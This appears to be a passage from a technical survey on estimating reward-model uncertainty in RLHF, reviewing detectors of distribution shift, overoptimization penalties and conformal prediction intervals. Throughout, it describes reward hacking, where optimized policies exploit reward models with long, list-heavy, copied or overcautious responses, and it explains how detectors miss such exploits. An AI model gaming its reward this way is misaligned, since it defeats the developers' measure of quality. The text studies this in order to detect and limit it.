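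They then used the measure as a penalty in reinforcement learning. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at around 600 steps and then declined, and its responses became excessively cautious. With the penalty, the win rate rose for longer and reached a higher maximum than with any of the alternatives, including ensembles. This is evidence from actual optimization, but it is unclear why the penalty helped. The overlap, and therefore the penalty, should be low for the first exploits that stand out from other responses. Since Sun and colleagues calculate the overlap against the policy's recent responses, it should rise once exploits become common, but by then the penalty would be about equal for most responses.

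Hong and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, where exact answers provide a dependable gold reward. The reward for each response was its utility multiplied by its confidence. The policy solved 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 51.4% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with an exact checker. With a different value of $\lambda$, their method reached only 50.2%, so changing this one setting made more difference than switching from the ordinary reward model. Multiplying by confidence is a doubtful way to discourage uncertain responses. If a response has a utility of −2, halving its confidence raises its reward to −1, and the zero point of the utilities is arbitrary.

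Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use random features for each response to represent aleatoric uncertainty and random last-layer weights to represent epistemic uncertainty. Their model also favors solutions with few active features, which they expect to suppress shortcuts such as length. They report substantially less overoptimization. Because this design changes the score as well as the uncertainty, a better policy wouldn't show that the uncertainty identifies errors. The preference for few features could also well retain length, since length is a single feature that predicts many labels.

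Other recent comparisons used only fixed data. In *RewardUQ*, the Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings, but an ensemble of heads did better on one of the three training datasets. The ranking rewards correct predictions whose intervals don't overlap and penalizes wrong ones. Larger language models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

Pan and colleagues evaluated each method on the half of the test responses where it was most confident. Their quantile model explained 54% of the variance in ratings on one dataset, 79% on another and 98% on a third, each time slightly more than the best alternative. Each method made its own predictions, so these figures reflect both how well it predicted ratings and how well it ranked its errors. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but they leave tests in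 reinforcement learning to future work.

Good calibration on familiar data is also an easy standard to meet. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) reexamined the question-answering tests that researchers have used for Bayesian adapters since Laplace-LoRA. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on several of them (from 91.2% to 91.8% on one). Temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's predictions by one fitted number, was often competitive with newer Bayesian methods. A reward model rescaled this way would still make the same best-of-N selections.

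## Can shift detectors tell when a reward score is unreliable?

A shift detector measures how different a response is from a reference collection, usually the reward model's training data or the reference policy's responses. It doesn't estimate the error in a score. Developers infer that a score is more likely to be wrong when the response is unlike those in the collection, and the detector's usefulness depends largely on how reliable that inference is.

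Some detectors score one response at a time, so a developer can use them to discard or penalize a candidate. Others compare a recent batch of responses with earlier ones to detect a change in distribution, which may be a reason to stop a training run. The two can disagree. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, for example, lists became far more common in the policies' responses during training. Any single list would have looked normal to the first kind of detector, but the second kind would soon have detected the change in their frequency.

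### An early test with shifted prompts and responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured how well a reward model performed on unfamiliar input. They used a DeBERTa reward model from the OpenAssistant project and pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data. To create a shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

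| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detector's AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by only 2 points and slightly reduced the calibration error. Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and made the model more overconfident. This is a problem for policy optimization, which changes the responses but not the prompts.

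The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced random words with increasing probability. As the responses became more garbled, accuracy fell first and confidence fell later, so calibration was worst for mild shifts. For severe shifts, calibration was better than on the original text, though it is unclear whether the original preference labels still apply to text that garbled. The translations behaved like text with about 15% of its words changed, which is a mild shift.

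The detector in the last two columns is an energy score, which LeVine and colleagues adapted from image classifiers. A classifier has one output per class, and each output tends to be high when the input resembles that class's training examples. If every output is low, the input is probably unfamiliar. The researchers put the rewards of the two responses in place of the class outputs:

$$E = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\big)$$

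A pair counts as shifted if its energy is above a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random shifted pair has higher energy than a random ordinary pair, so guessing gives 50%. The detector beat guessing, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the translated responses also flagged 71% of the English ones. It worked best on severe shifts, but the reward model was most overconfident on mild ones.

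The energy score has a worse problem under optimization, which these fixed tests could not show. Any policy that succeeds in raising its proxy reward will lower the energy, which makes its responses look more familiar. For example, two responses with a reward of 0 have an energy of −0.7. If an exploit with a reward of 7 replaces one of them, the energy falls to −7.0. Low rewards raise the energy, but a low reward can mean that the response is bad rather than unfamiliar. The arbitrary offset that each prompt adds to its scores also shifts the energy by the same amount.

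### Predicting the reward model's features

Yu, Wu and Block tested a detector that doesn't use the reward itself in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They adapted an exploration method from reinforcement learning by turning its bonus into a penalty, which they called caution. In the original method, a small network learns to predict a fixed function of the states an agent visits, and the agent gets a bonus for states where the prediction is bad, because those are probably new.

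The fixed function $T(x,y)$ is the reward model's hidden state after its first ten layers. A lighter network $P$ learns to reproduce that state from the same text, using up to 5,000 of the reference policy's answers to training problems from GSM8K, and needs no labels. For a new response, the penalized score is

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

with both terms rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is no fixed threshold. Instead, $\lambda$ sets how much reward a response needs to make up for being unfamiliar.

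In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, a DeBERTa reward model scored them, and the gold reward was whether the final answer was correct. The predictor had seen only GSM8K, so MATH-500 tested it on harder mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard on other kinds of reasoning. At $N = 512$, the selected answers were correct this often:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
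|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Detector alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell by 7.7 points as $N$ increased. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell by 1.5 points. So the penalty removed most, but not all, of the overoptimization in this range.

The last row shows selection by the detector alone, which ignores the reward and picks the answer whose features are easiest to predict. On BIG-Bench Hard this gave 22.1%, and adding the reward back halved it. A higher reward must therefore have been evidence against an answer, at least among the candidates that compete for selection at $N = 512$. An error bar can't correct a score that ranks answers in the wrong order. It would have been better to stop using this reward model on these problems, but finding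 that out required the correct answers. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward to the detector improved the result by only 0.8 points.

Typical answers may tend to be correct largely because of formatting. The prompt included an instruction to finish with four hash marks followed by the number. In the paper's examples, wrong answers with high rewards were long and lacked this ending, while answers that scored well on the detector had it. Yu, Wu and Block also note that most responses to the easier problems contain the right answer, but some are not in the required format, and the detector at least filters those out. A one-line rule that discards answers without hash marks might achieve a good part of the gain. The paper's baselines include several softer versions of best-of-N but no such rule.

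The researchers also replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialized network, as in the original exploration method. The reward alone gave 71.2% accuracy on GSM8K at $N = 512$. The best penalty based on reward-model features raised this to 81.0%, while the best one based on random features raised it to only 74.9%. No penalty based on random features beat the reward model's peak accuracy of 78.9%. The detector therefore depends on the reward model having learned useful distinctions. It probably can't detect an exploit that the first ten layers represent in the same way as an ordinary answer, which is the feature collapse described in the previous section.

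Predicting the features more accurately didn't help. Predictors with the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of the lighter ones, but accuracy at $N = 512$ was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the lighter ones. A very good predictor probably also does well on unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

Yu, Wu and Block proved that, in a simplified linear setting, the penalty recovers almost all of the attainable true reward as $N$ grows, while ordinary best-of-N still loses a fixed fraction of it. The proof assumes that the reward model makes errors only on unfamiliar responses, meaning that it is exactly right along some directions in feature space and wrong only along directions that the predictor never learned.

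### Support in the training data

Probability is a more direct measure of familiarity. Developers already compute each response's probability under the reference policy for the KL penalty, and they could flag any response whose average log-probability per token falls below a threshold. But a low probability is only weak evidence that a response is unfamiliar to the reward model, whose training data may contain many examples of a style that the policy rarely uses. The test is even weaker in best-of-N sampling, because the reference policy generated every candidate.

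Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead estimated how probable each token of a response was under the reward model's own training data. Their reward model kept the language model's next-token output, which reward models normally lack. They trained this output to predict the text of the preference data and a second output to predict the reward. They called a token unsupported if its predicted probability was below 0.0001, and a response unsupported if it contained any such token.

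They then checked whether unsupported responses really had less reliable scores. They collected the responses that a policy wrote during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. In three training runs, the proxy agreed with the gold reward model on 75.9%, 71.6% and 74.8% of pairs with supported responses, which is about its accuracy on a normal test set. For unsupported responses the figures were 58.1%, 62.3% and 59.0%, not far above chance. Few other experiments test so directly whether a detector finds errors under real optimization, and this one did find them. (Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on, so part of the gap may reflect heavier optimization in general.)

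Many errors still go unflagged. If half the responses are unsupported, the first run's figures imply that 37% of the proxy's wrong comparisons involve supported responses. The one-token rule is also more likely to flag longer responses, even good ones. Suppose each token of a good response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsupported. The rule would then flag 5% of good 50-token responses and 39% of good 500-token responses.

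Dai and colleagues built the detector into PPO. During training, a second network estimates how much reward each partial response will lead to, and their algorithm assigns a fixed low value after any unsupported token. The policy learns to avoid these tokens, and the values of supported tokens need no penalty. With proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a gold model of 8 billion, gold reward kept rising throughout training, while most alternatives, including ensembles, overoptimized. The method also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where a KL penalty had failed, which supports the idea that distance from the reference policy is the wrong thing to limit.

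The researchers also tested their method on real preference data, with GPT-4o as the judge. The initial model had an Elo score of 1,178. With ordinary PPO, the score rose to 1,182 halfway through training and fell to 1,164 by the end. With their method, it rose to 1,225 halfway through and 1,254 by the end. The method was not very sensitive to the threshold. Values from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well, and progress was slower with values ten times above or below that range.

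The paper includes a proof that the policy's proxy reward improves steadily until the policy is the best one that uses only supported tokens. The evidence about true reward comes only from the experiments. Dai and colleagues say that their method doesn't address a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences. Lists made of common words would pass no matter how many the policy writes, because they contain no unsupported tokens. Repetitive text may also pass, because language models usually assign high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times.

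### Outliers in a compressed feature space

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to make exploits stand out by changing the reward model. Their model first compresses the text $X$ into a latent vector $S$, then computes the reward from $S$ alone. Training maximizes

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $Y$ is the preference label and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term keeps whatever helps to predict preferences, and the second discards other details of the text.

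Miao and colleagues noticed that after heavy optimization, many of the policy's responses lay far from the reference policy's responses in this latent space. To measure this, they group the optimized policy's responses into clusters and take the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest response by the reference policy. The Cluster Separation Index is the sum of these distances, each multiplied by the number of responses in its cluster. It describes a batch, so it can't be used to judge a single response. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between 600 and 700 training steps and stayed high. They propose stopping training when this happens, but acknowledge that the index has some delay and requires generating responses to a test set.

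A year later, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a score for each response. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's latent vectors, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a vector $s$ is

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu).$$

This measures distance relative to how much the reference responses vary in each direction. Suppose there are two uncorrelated directions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response at $(3, 0)$ has $d^2 = 9$. A response at $(2, 0.5)$ is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but it has $d^2 = 4 + 25 = 29$, because reference responses are hardly ever that far from the mean in the second direction. If the latent vectors are normally distributed, 1% of reference responses have $d^2$ above 9.2, so a threshold of 9.2 would flag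 the second response and pass the first.

The share of a batch above the threshold can be used to monitor the whole distribution. It should be about 1% before optimization. In training runs with ordinary reward models, it stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The researchers also subtracted the distance $d$ from the reward during training as a penalty. On harmlessness prompts, where some exploits had remained, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 2 policy in 39% of comparisons and the policy without the penalty in 16%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 28% and 24%.

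Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the outliers matched the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploits. But GPT-4 worked from a list of known symptoms (excessive caution, answers that miss the point, and wordy or repetitive text), so the result covers only conspicuous exploits that researchers already knew about. Outliers in the latent space of an ordinary reward model were not a reliable sign of exploits, so a developer would have to train one of these compressed models as a monitor. The compression also keeps any bias that helps predict the labels, such as a preference for length, so a moderately long response would not be an outlier.

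### Testing a stream of responses for change

A developer who watches a monitor throughout training has many chances to see a false alarm. Statisticians limit this risk by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose 8% of a policy's responses have been lists. A gambler starts with $1 and, after each response, multiplies the capital by 6.25 if the response is a list and by 0.54 if it isn't. While the share of lists stays at 8%, the expected multiplier is 1, so the chance that the capital ever reaches $100 is at most 1%. If the share rises to 50%, the capital typically passes $100 after about eight responses.

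Conformal test martingales apply this idea without knowing the original distribution. A developer chooses any score for how unusual a response is, such as a Mahalanobis distance or a prediction error. The p-value of each new response is the fraction of responses so far that are at least as unusual, with ties broken at random. If the responses are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whichever score is chosen. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the test as gambling against that uniform distribution. One simple bet multiplies the capital by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.56 for a p-value of 0.8. Large capital is then evidence against exchangeability, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

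However, a policy's responses are not exchangeable during training, because each update is meant to change them. An alarm therefore shows only that training has had an effect. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these tests, treats an alarm as accumulated evidence of change and leaves open what to do about it.

The tests can also miss harmful changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports simulations in which a change in the mix of classes lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. When the change came at the beginning, the capital didn't grow, because the test was comparing each new example with examples that had already shifted. When the test ran on unchanged data first, it detected the change in only a small fraction of 50 runs. A monitor for a policy should therefore begin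 with plenty of responses from before optimization, though even that may not be enough.

Some of these misses come from the choice of bet. *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that one popular bet can detect only a change in the average p-value, and offers a wider family of bets that also respond to changes in spread and shape. But *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that no bet can catch every shift. It constructs a drastic shift that leaves the p-values exactly uniform, so no bet on them can detect it, even though the unusualness score uses full knowledge of the original distribution.

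A more useful test is possible if people label each response as good or bad. A policy that improves will write good responses more often, while a policy that finds an exploit will also change what bad responses look like, since some of them now have high scores. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) gives martingales that separate evidence for these two kinds of change, but they need a true label for every response, which would be expensive.

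### Good responses can be unfamiliar and bad ones familiar

All of these detectors, except those that use labels, measure novelty. Novelty and error can go together, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment, but they don't always. The reward model was almost as accurate on translated prompts as on English ones, even though the translated prompts were more unusual by the energy score.

The mismatch matters more as the policy gets better. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 500 attempts, the correct solution is one of its least typical responses, and a strong novelty penalty could rule it out. On GSM8K, where the policy was usually right, a preference for typical answers did little harm. A developer who wants the policy to learn something new wants responses that were rare before training, and no novelty detector can distinguish these from equally rare exploits.

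Detectors can also fail in the opposite way, by missing exploits that look familiar. A detector might flag the most extreme of the long, copied summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but a policy could still write much longer summaries and copy much more without triggering it. Using ensemble disagreement as the detector doesn't avoid this if every member rewards the same habit.

### Rare exploits and false alarms

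Suppose 1% of responses are exploits, and a detector catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of other responses. Out of 10,000 responses, it flags 95 of the 100 exploits and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 95 of the 590 flagged responses are exploits, a precision of 16%.

Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to flagged responses. In best-of-64, discarding them removes about three harmless candidates per prompt, which does little harm unless those three tend to be the best. People who review flagged responses by hand will spend five out of six reviews on harmless ones. Precision rises as exploits become more common, reaching 89% when they make up 30% of responses, but by then the policy has already learned the exploit.

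The assumed error rates are also optimistic. If the detector's scores for exploits and for other responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, catching 95% of exploits with a false-alarm rate of 5% requires an AUROC of 99%. The energy score reached an AUROC of 73% on translated responses. With its false-alarm rate of 71%, precision would be 1.3%, hardly better than flagging responses at random.

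Detectors that look for exploits directly do better. *RH-Detect* (October 2026) combines examples of reward hacking from eleven public datasets and tests whether language models can recognize them. On its main set of open-ended tasks, the AUROC ranged from 81.7% to 96.2%. The four strongest models were less accurate on two of the datasets, and *RH-Detect* says that tasks with many steps of tool use most need further work. Fine-tuning improved detection unevenly, and the gains didn't carry over to other types of task. Under the same assumption of normal scores, a detector with an AUROC of 96.2% that caught 95% of exploits would also flag about 19% of the other responses. If 1% of responses were exploits, only about 5% of the flagged responses would be exploits.

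Missed exploits matter more as optimization gets stronger. Suppose the exploits in the first example outscore every ordinary response, and a developer discards everything the detector flags. The missed exploits make up 0.05% of all draws. Best-of-64 sampling would still return a missed exploit for 3% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 would return one for 39%.

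## What does conformal prediction guarantee for a reward?

Ensemble spreads, Bayesian variances and novelty scores can rank responses by how unreliable their predicted rewards seem, but none of them guarantees a limit on the error. Conformal prediction can turn any of them into an interval that contains a target quantity with a chosen probability, such as 90%. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, it needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. If the reward model is bad, the intervals are wide. It is harder to establish what quantity the intervals cover, since nobody observes the true reward, and which responses the guarantee applies to.

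### From residuals to an interval

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Suppose a reward model predicts the ratings that annotators would give, and a developer has 99 rated responses that played no part in training. These form the calibration set. For each one, the developer calculates a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the prediction fits. The simplest choice is the residual, the absolute difference between the rating and the prediction. For a miscoverage rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, meaning 90% coverage, the developer sorts the $n = 99$ residuals and takes the one at position

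$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90.$$

If the 90th smallest residual is 1.4, every new response gets an interval of its predicted rating plus or minus 1.4.

The proof only requires counting. Add the new response's residual to the other 99 and sort all 100 from smallest to largest. If the new response is drawn in the same way as the calibration responses, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. The interval contains the new rating if the residual is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. The argument doesn't depend on the reward model or the shape of the error distribution, so it also works for heavy-tailed errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general result: coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, without ties,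 at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

With only eight calibration responses, $k$ would be 9, but there is no ninth residual, so the interval has to be infinite. The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. The true coverage varies between sets, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 99 ratings and about 1 point for sets of 999.

"The same kind of thing" means that the 100 responses, with their ratings, are exchangeable, so reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the first 99 responses answer only ten prompts, the 100 generally aren't exchangeable, because responses to the same prompt tend to share errors and the new response may answer a new prompt. The main difficulty for rewards is that exchangeability also fails when an optimizer picks the new response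 for its high score.

### Intervals of varying width

Intervals of one fixed width can't limit optimization against a reward model. Scoring each response by the lower end of its interval subtracts the same 1.4 from every prediction, which leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-N makes the same selections. To change the selections, the intervals must be wider for some responses than for others.

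One way to do this is to divide each residual by an uncertainty estimate $u$, such as an ensemble's spread. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.5, each interval extends $2.5u$ on either side of the prediction. This multiplier corrects the overall size of $u$, so if an ensemble's spread is ten times too small, the multiplier is ten times larger. Because the developer compares predictions with actual ratings, the multiplier also compensates, on average, for errors that all the members share.

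But calibration multiplies every response's uncertainty estimate by the same factor, so it doesn't change which responses look most uncertain. If an ensemble overrates wordy answers and gives them the lowest uncertainty, those answers will still have the narrowest intervals. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that coverage holds even if the nonconformity scores are random noise, although the resulting prediction sets are useless.

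Another option is quantile regression, where the model predicts, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the rating, and calibration moves both outward or inward by the same amount. A pessimistic estimate uses only the lower end. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on reward models that grade the steps of a solution, uses a one-sided version. It measures how far each calibration label falls below a predicted quantile, then lowers all the predictions by a correction based on these shortfalls. If the predicted quantile is 3.0 and the correction is 0.4, the lower bound is 2.6.

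### Coverage on average and coverage for one response

The counting argument proves marginal coverage, which is an average over responses. Conditional coverage would require the interval to contain the rating with 90% probability for each particular response:

$$P\big(R \in I(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad \text{versus} \qquad P\big(R \in I(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \;\text{ for every } x.$$

Here $X$ is a prompt with its response, $R$ is the rating and $I(X)$ is the interval.

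Suppose four fifths of the responses are casual chat, where the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5, and one fifth are computer programs, where the standard deviation is 2. If the residuals in each group are normally distributed, an interval of plus or minus 1.41 covers 90% of the ratings overall, but it covers 99.5% of the ratings for chat and only 52% of those for programs.

A developer who knows the groups in advance can calibrate each one separately. The intervals then extend 0.82 for chat and 3.3 for programs, and each group has 90% coverage. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) calibrates separately for each task, using vision-language models that rate outputs on a whole-number scale. As the title suggests, a judge can rank outputs well and still give unreliable absolute scores, so wide intervals for ratings don't necessarily mean the ranking is bad.

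Calibration can't be done separately for every response. A finite calibration set rarely contains another copy of a given response, so without further assumptions it can't be used to estimate the error on that response.

### What the intervals cover

The conformal guarantee assumes that the calibration set contains the quantity of interest. It never contains true reward, so developers have to use something observable instead.

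An interval for numerical ratings covers the next annotator's rating, not the average rating. If half the annotators rate a response 2 and the other half 4, a reward model that predicts 3 has the average right, but its interval must stretch from 2 to 4 to cover either rating reliably. Rating intervals can also be far too narrow. If annotators overrate long answers and the reward model has learned to do the same, its residuals are small, so its intervals are narrow even though its predictions for long answers are too high.

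Using ratings also calls for a model trained to predict them, because a reward model trained on preference pairs has an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which would end up in the residuals.

For preference labels, conformal prediction gives a set that contains "A preferred", "B preferred", or both. A set with both labels always includes the annotator's choice, but it doesn't indicate which response that was. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calibrated such sets on 500 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences, and tested them on 1,200. With the paper's method and a 90% target, the sets contained the annotator's choice 89.0% of the time and had an average of 1.66 labels.

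Two thirds of the sets therefore included both labels. These sets always contain the correct label, so the single-label sets must have been right only about 67% of the time for overall coverage to be 89%. A developer who read "90% coverage" as 90% confidence in each predicted winner would be far too confident.

*RewardUQ* also uses preference labels, but uses them to evaluate reward intervals by checking whether the preferred response's interval overlaps with the rejected one's. This tests the ordering but not the coverage, because two intervals can be far apart and in the right order while both miss the true rewards.

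In experiments, a gold reward model can score any response, including heavily optimized ones, so researchers can measure coverage directly. But the intervals then cover another network's score, which may share the proxy's biases. An exact answer check avoids these biases but reduces the target to right or wrong.

### From observed preferences to latent rewards

The remaining candidate is the latent reward difference, the gap $r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$ that determines how often people choose A over B in the Bradley-Terry model. Nobody observes this gap, even for old responses. Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026) point out in *Beyond Prediction* that valid sets for such a quantity are impossible without additional structure. Their method, LatentCP, requires a forward model, a known formula for the probability of each observation given the hidden quantity, but no assumption about how the hidden quantity varies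 from case to case. In their wildfire example, a hidden fire intensity determines the probability of each number of fires.

LatentCP-DPO applies this to preferences, with Bradley-Terry as the forward model. It uses two miscoverage rates, $\alpha$ for the rewards and a smaller $\gamma$ for the labels. The HelpSteer2 experiment used $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.04$, so the method first builds label sets with 96% coverage. It then calculates how likely each possible reward gap is to produce a label outside the set, and keeps the gap if this probability is at most $\gamma/\alpha$, or 0.133.

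If the label set contains only "A preferred", the method keeps the gaps that give A at least an 86.7% chance of being preferred, which means

$$r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B) \;\ge\; \log\frac{\alpha-\gamma}{\gamma} = \log 6.5 \approx 1.87.$$

If the label set contains both labels, the method keeps every gap.

The guarantee follows from Markov's inequality. For the true gap, the probability that the label falls outside the set averages at most $\gamma$ over pairs. This probability can therefore exceed $\gamma/\alpha$ for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of pairs, so the method discards the true gap for at most 30% of pairs.

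These sets are poorly suited to detecting overoptimization because they give only a minimum for the reward gap between two responses. Suppose a reward model scores an exploit 10 points above an ordinary response, but the true gap is 2. The set "at least 1.87" contains both values, so it gives no reason to doubt the model's 10-point gap.

The guarantee can hold even when every informative set is wrong. Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer A in every pair, which corresponds to a true gap of 0.85, and the model used to build the sets always favors A, but with a confidence that varies for no good reason. A label set containing only "A preferred" misses 30% of the time, so 96% label coverage allows about 13% of pairs to have such sets. For each of these pairs, the method wrongly concludes that the gap is at least 1.87. For the other 87%, it doesn't rule out any gap, so the sets of possible gaps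 contain the true gap for 87% of pairs, above the promised 70%.

The result also depends on the preference model being correct. Liu and colleagues proved that if the true preference probabilities differ from the Bradley-Terry ones by $\Delta$ on average, the miscoverage can rise to

$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\gamma}\right).$$

With the same settings, a discrepancy of 4 percentage points doubles the bound from 30% to 60%, and at about 9 points the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Annotator bias can cause a discrepancy this large. If annotators choose the longer response 10 points more often than its quality justifies, the sets may still cover a reward that explains those choices, but they are no longer guaranteed to cover quality.

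In a simulation with known rewards, the sets contained those rewards 97.5% of the time, far above the guaranteed 70%. The researchers assigned rewards to six responses for each of many real prompts, then generated rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses. Coverage barely changed when they swapped two neighboring responses in 10% of the rankings. Because the swaps were random, this test doesn't show how a consistent bias toward longer responses would affect coverage.

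### Training on the worst case

LatentCP-DPO uses the sets to train a policy. It fits a pilot policy to some of the labeled pairs, calibrates the label sets on others, and trains the final policy on new pairs without labels. For each new pair, it finds the reward gap in the set that makes the policy's implied preferences look worst, and adjusts the policy to do as well as possible in that case.

Let $z$ be the policy's implicit reward for A minus its implicit reward for B. When the label set is "A preferred", the objective for that pair is

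$$\log \sigma(z) - \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\max(z, 0).$$

Ordinary DPO has only the first term, which always favors a larger $z$. The second term moves the optimum to $\sigma(z) = 1 - \gamma/\alpha$, which is an 86.7% preference for A in the HelpSteer2 experiment. For positive $z$, the objective is identical to DPO with 13.3% of the labels reversed. When the set contains both labels, the optimum is $z = 0$, meaning no preference between the responses.

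This caution causes a bias that more data may not remove. Liu and colleagues prove this using a problem with one prompt and two responses. The label set is the same every time, so the trained policy's gap can only be 1.87, 0 or −1.87 (if the allowed range includes these values). If the true gap is 0.5, all three are wrong, and adding a million more unlabeled copies of the pair would not change the result.

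They also proved a more general lower bound. For some preference problems, the policy's shortfall in KL-penalized reward is at least a constant times

$$\frac{d}{n_{\mathrm{opt}}} + \left(1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\alpha}\right)^2\left(\gamma + \frac{1}{n_{\mathrm{cal}}}\right).$$

Here $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $n_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the number of unlabeled pairs and $n_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the number of calibration labels. The first term goes to zero as the number of unlabeled pairs grows, but the second stays the same. This worst-case result requires an unlucky pilot sample and then holds with probability at least 1/16.

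The bias can be small. In a simulation with 48 kinds of pairs, the average shortfall was 0.00057 with 128 unlabeled pairs and leveled off at 0.000027 with about a million.

On real data, the clearest benefit was resistance to noisy labels. The researchers reversed 20% of the HelpSteer2 labels used for training and calibration and trained for 16 passes through the data. Between the fourth and eighth passes, ordinary DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. This makes sense because the method resembles training with some labels reversed, which also discourages a model from fitting every label exactly.

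However, accuracy on preference pairs is weak evidence about the quality of the policy's responses. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the two for DPO. Liu and colleagues also compared generated responses on 128 prompts, where a learned reward model scored their method's responses 0.1247 on average and ordinary DPO's 0.1238. They didn't test whether true reward falls under heavier optimization.

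### Weighting preference pairs

In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) build conformal prediction sets for the answers in a preference pair, not for rewards or preference labels. The nonconformity score measures how unusual an answer is for the language model, either by its negative log-probability or, if probabilities are unavailable, by how rarely the model gives similar answers to the same prompt. With 100 calibration examples, they build one set with 50% coverage and another with 80%. They then multiply each pair's loss, in DPO or reward-model training, by a weight that depends on which sets the two answers belong to.

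The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to these weights. It concerns how often a set contains a correct answer, and a set with one correct answer and nineteen wrong ones counts as a success, so being in the set doesn't make an answer reliable. The weighting rule is also puzzling, because Chen and colleagues treat the higher-coverage set as more reliable, although the smaller 50% set is harder to get into.

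The method slightly improved the trained policies. GPT-4o scored their responses out of 100, and the average score rose by 0.3 to 1.6 points in all 18 combinations of language model, dataset and training method. In direct comparisons on summaries, GPT-4o preferred the new policy to one trained with ordinary DPO 56% to 64% of the time. These results support using the weights as a training heuristic, but they don't show that the weights measure how reliable a reward is.

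### Interval widths as weights in GRPO

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes the most direct use of conformal intervals in reinforcement learning, a method called UARM. Pan and colleagues train a reward model to predict $K+1$ quantiles of a response's rating, at evenly spaced probability levels, and use the median as the reward. The quantiles divide the rating scale into $K$ bins that should each contain the rating with probability $1/K$, so the bins are narrower where the predicted probability density is higher.

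For any number $m$, the method finds the shortest run of $m$ neighboring bins. A calibration response's nonconformity score is the smallest $m$ whose run contains the actual rating. Suppose there are ten bins and 99 calibration responses, and the 90th smallest score is 9. The 90% interval for every new response is then its shortest run of nine bins.

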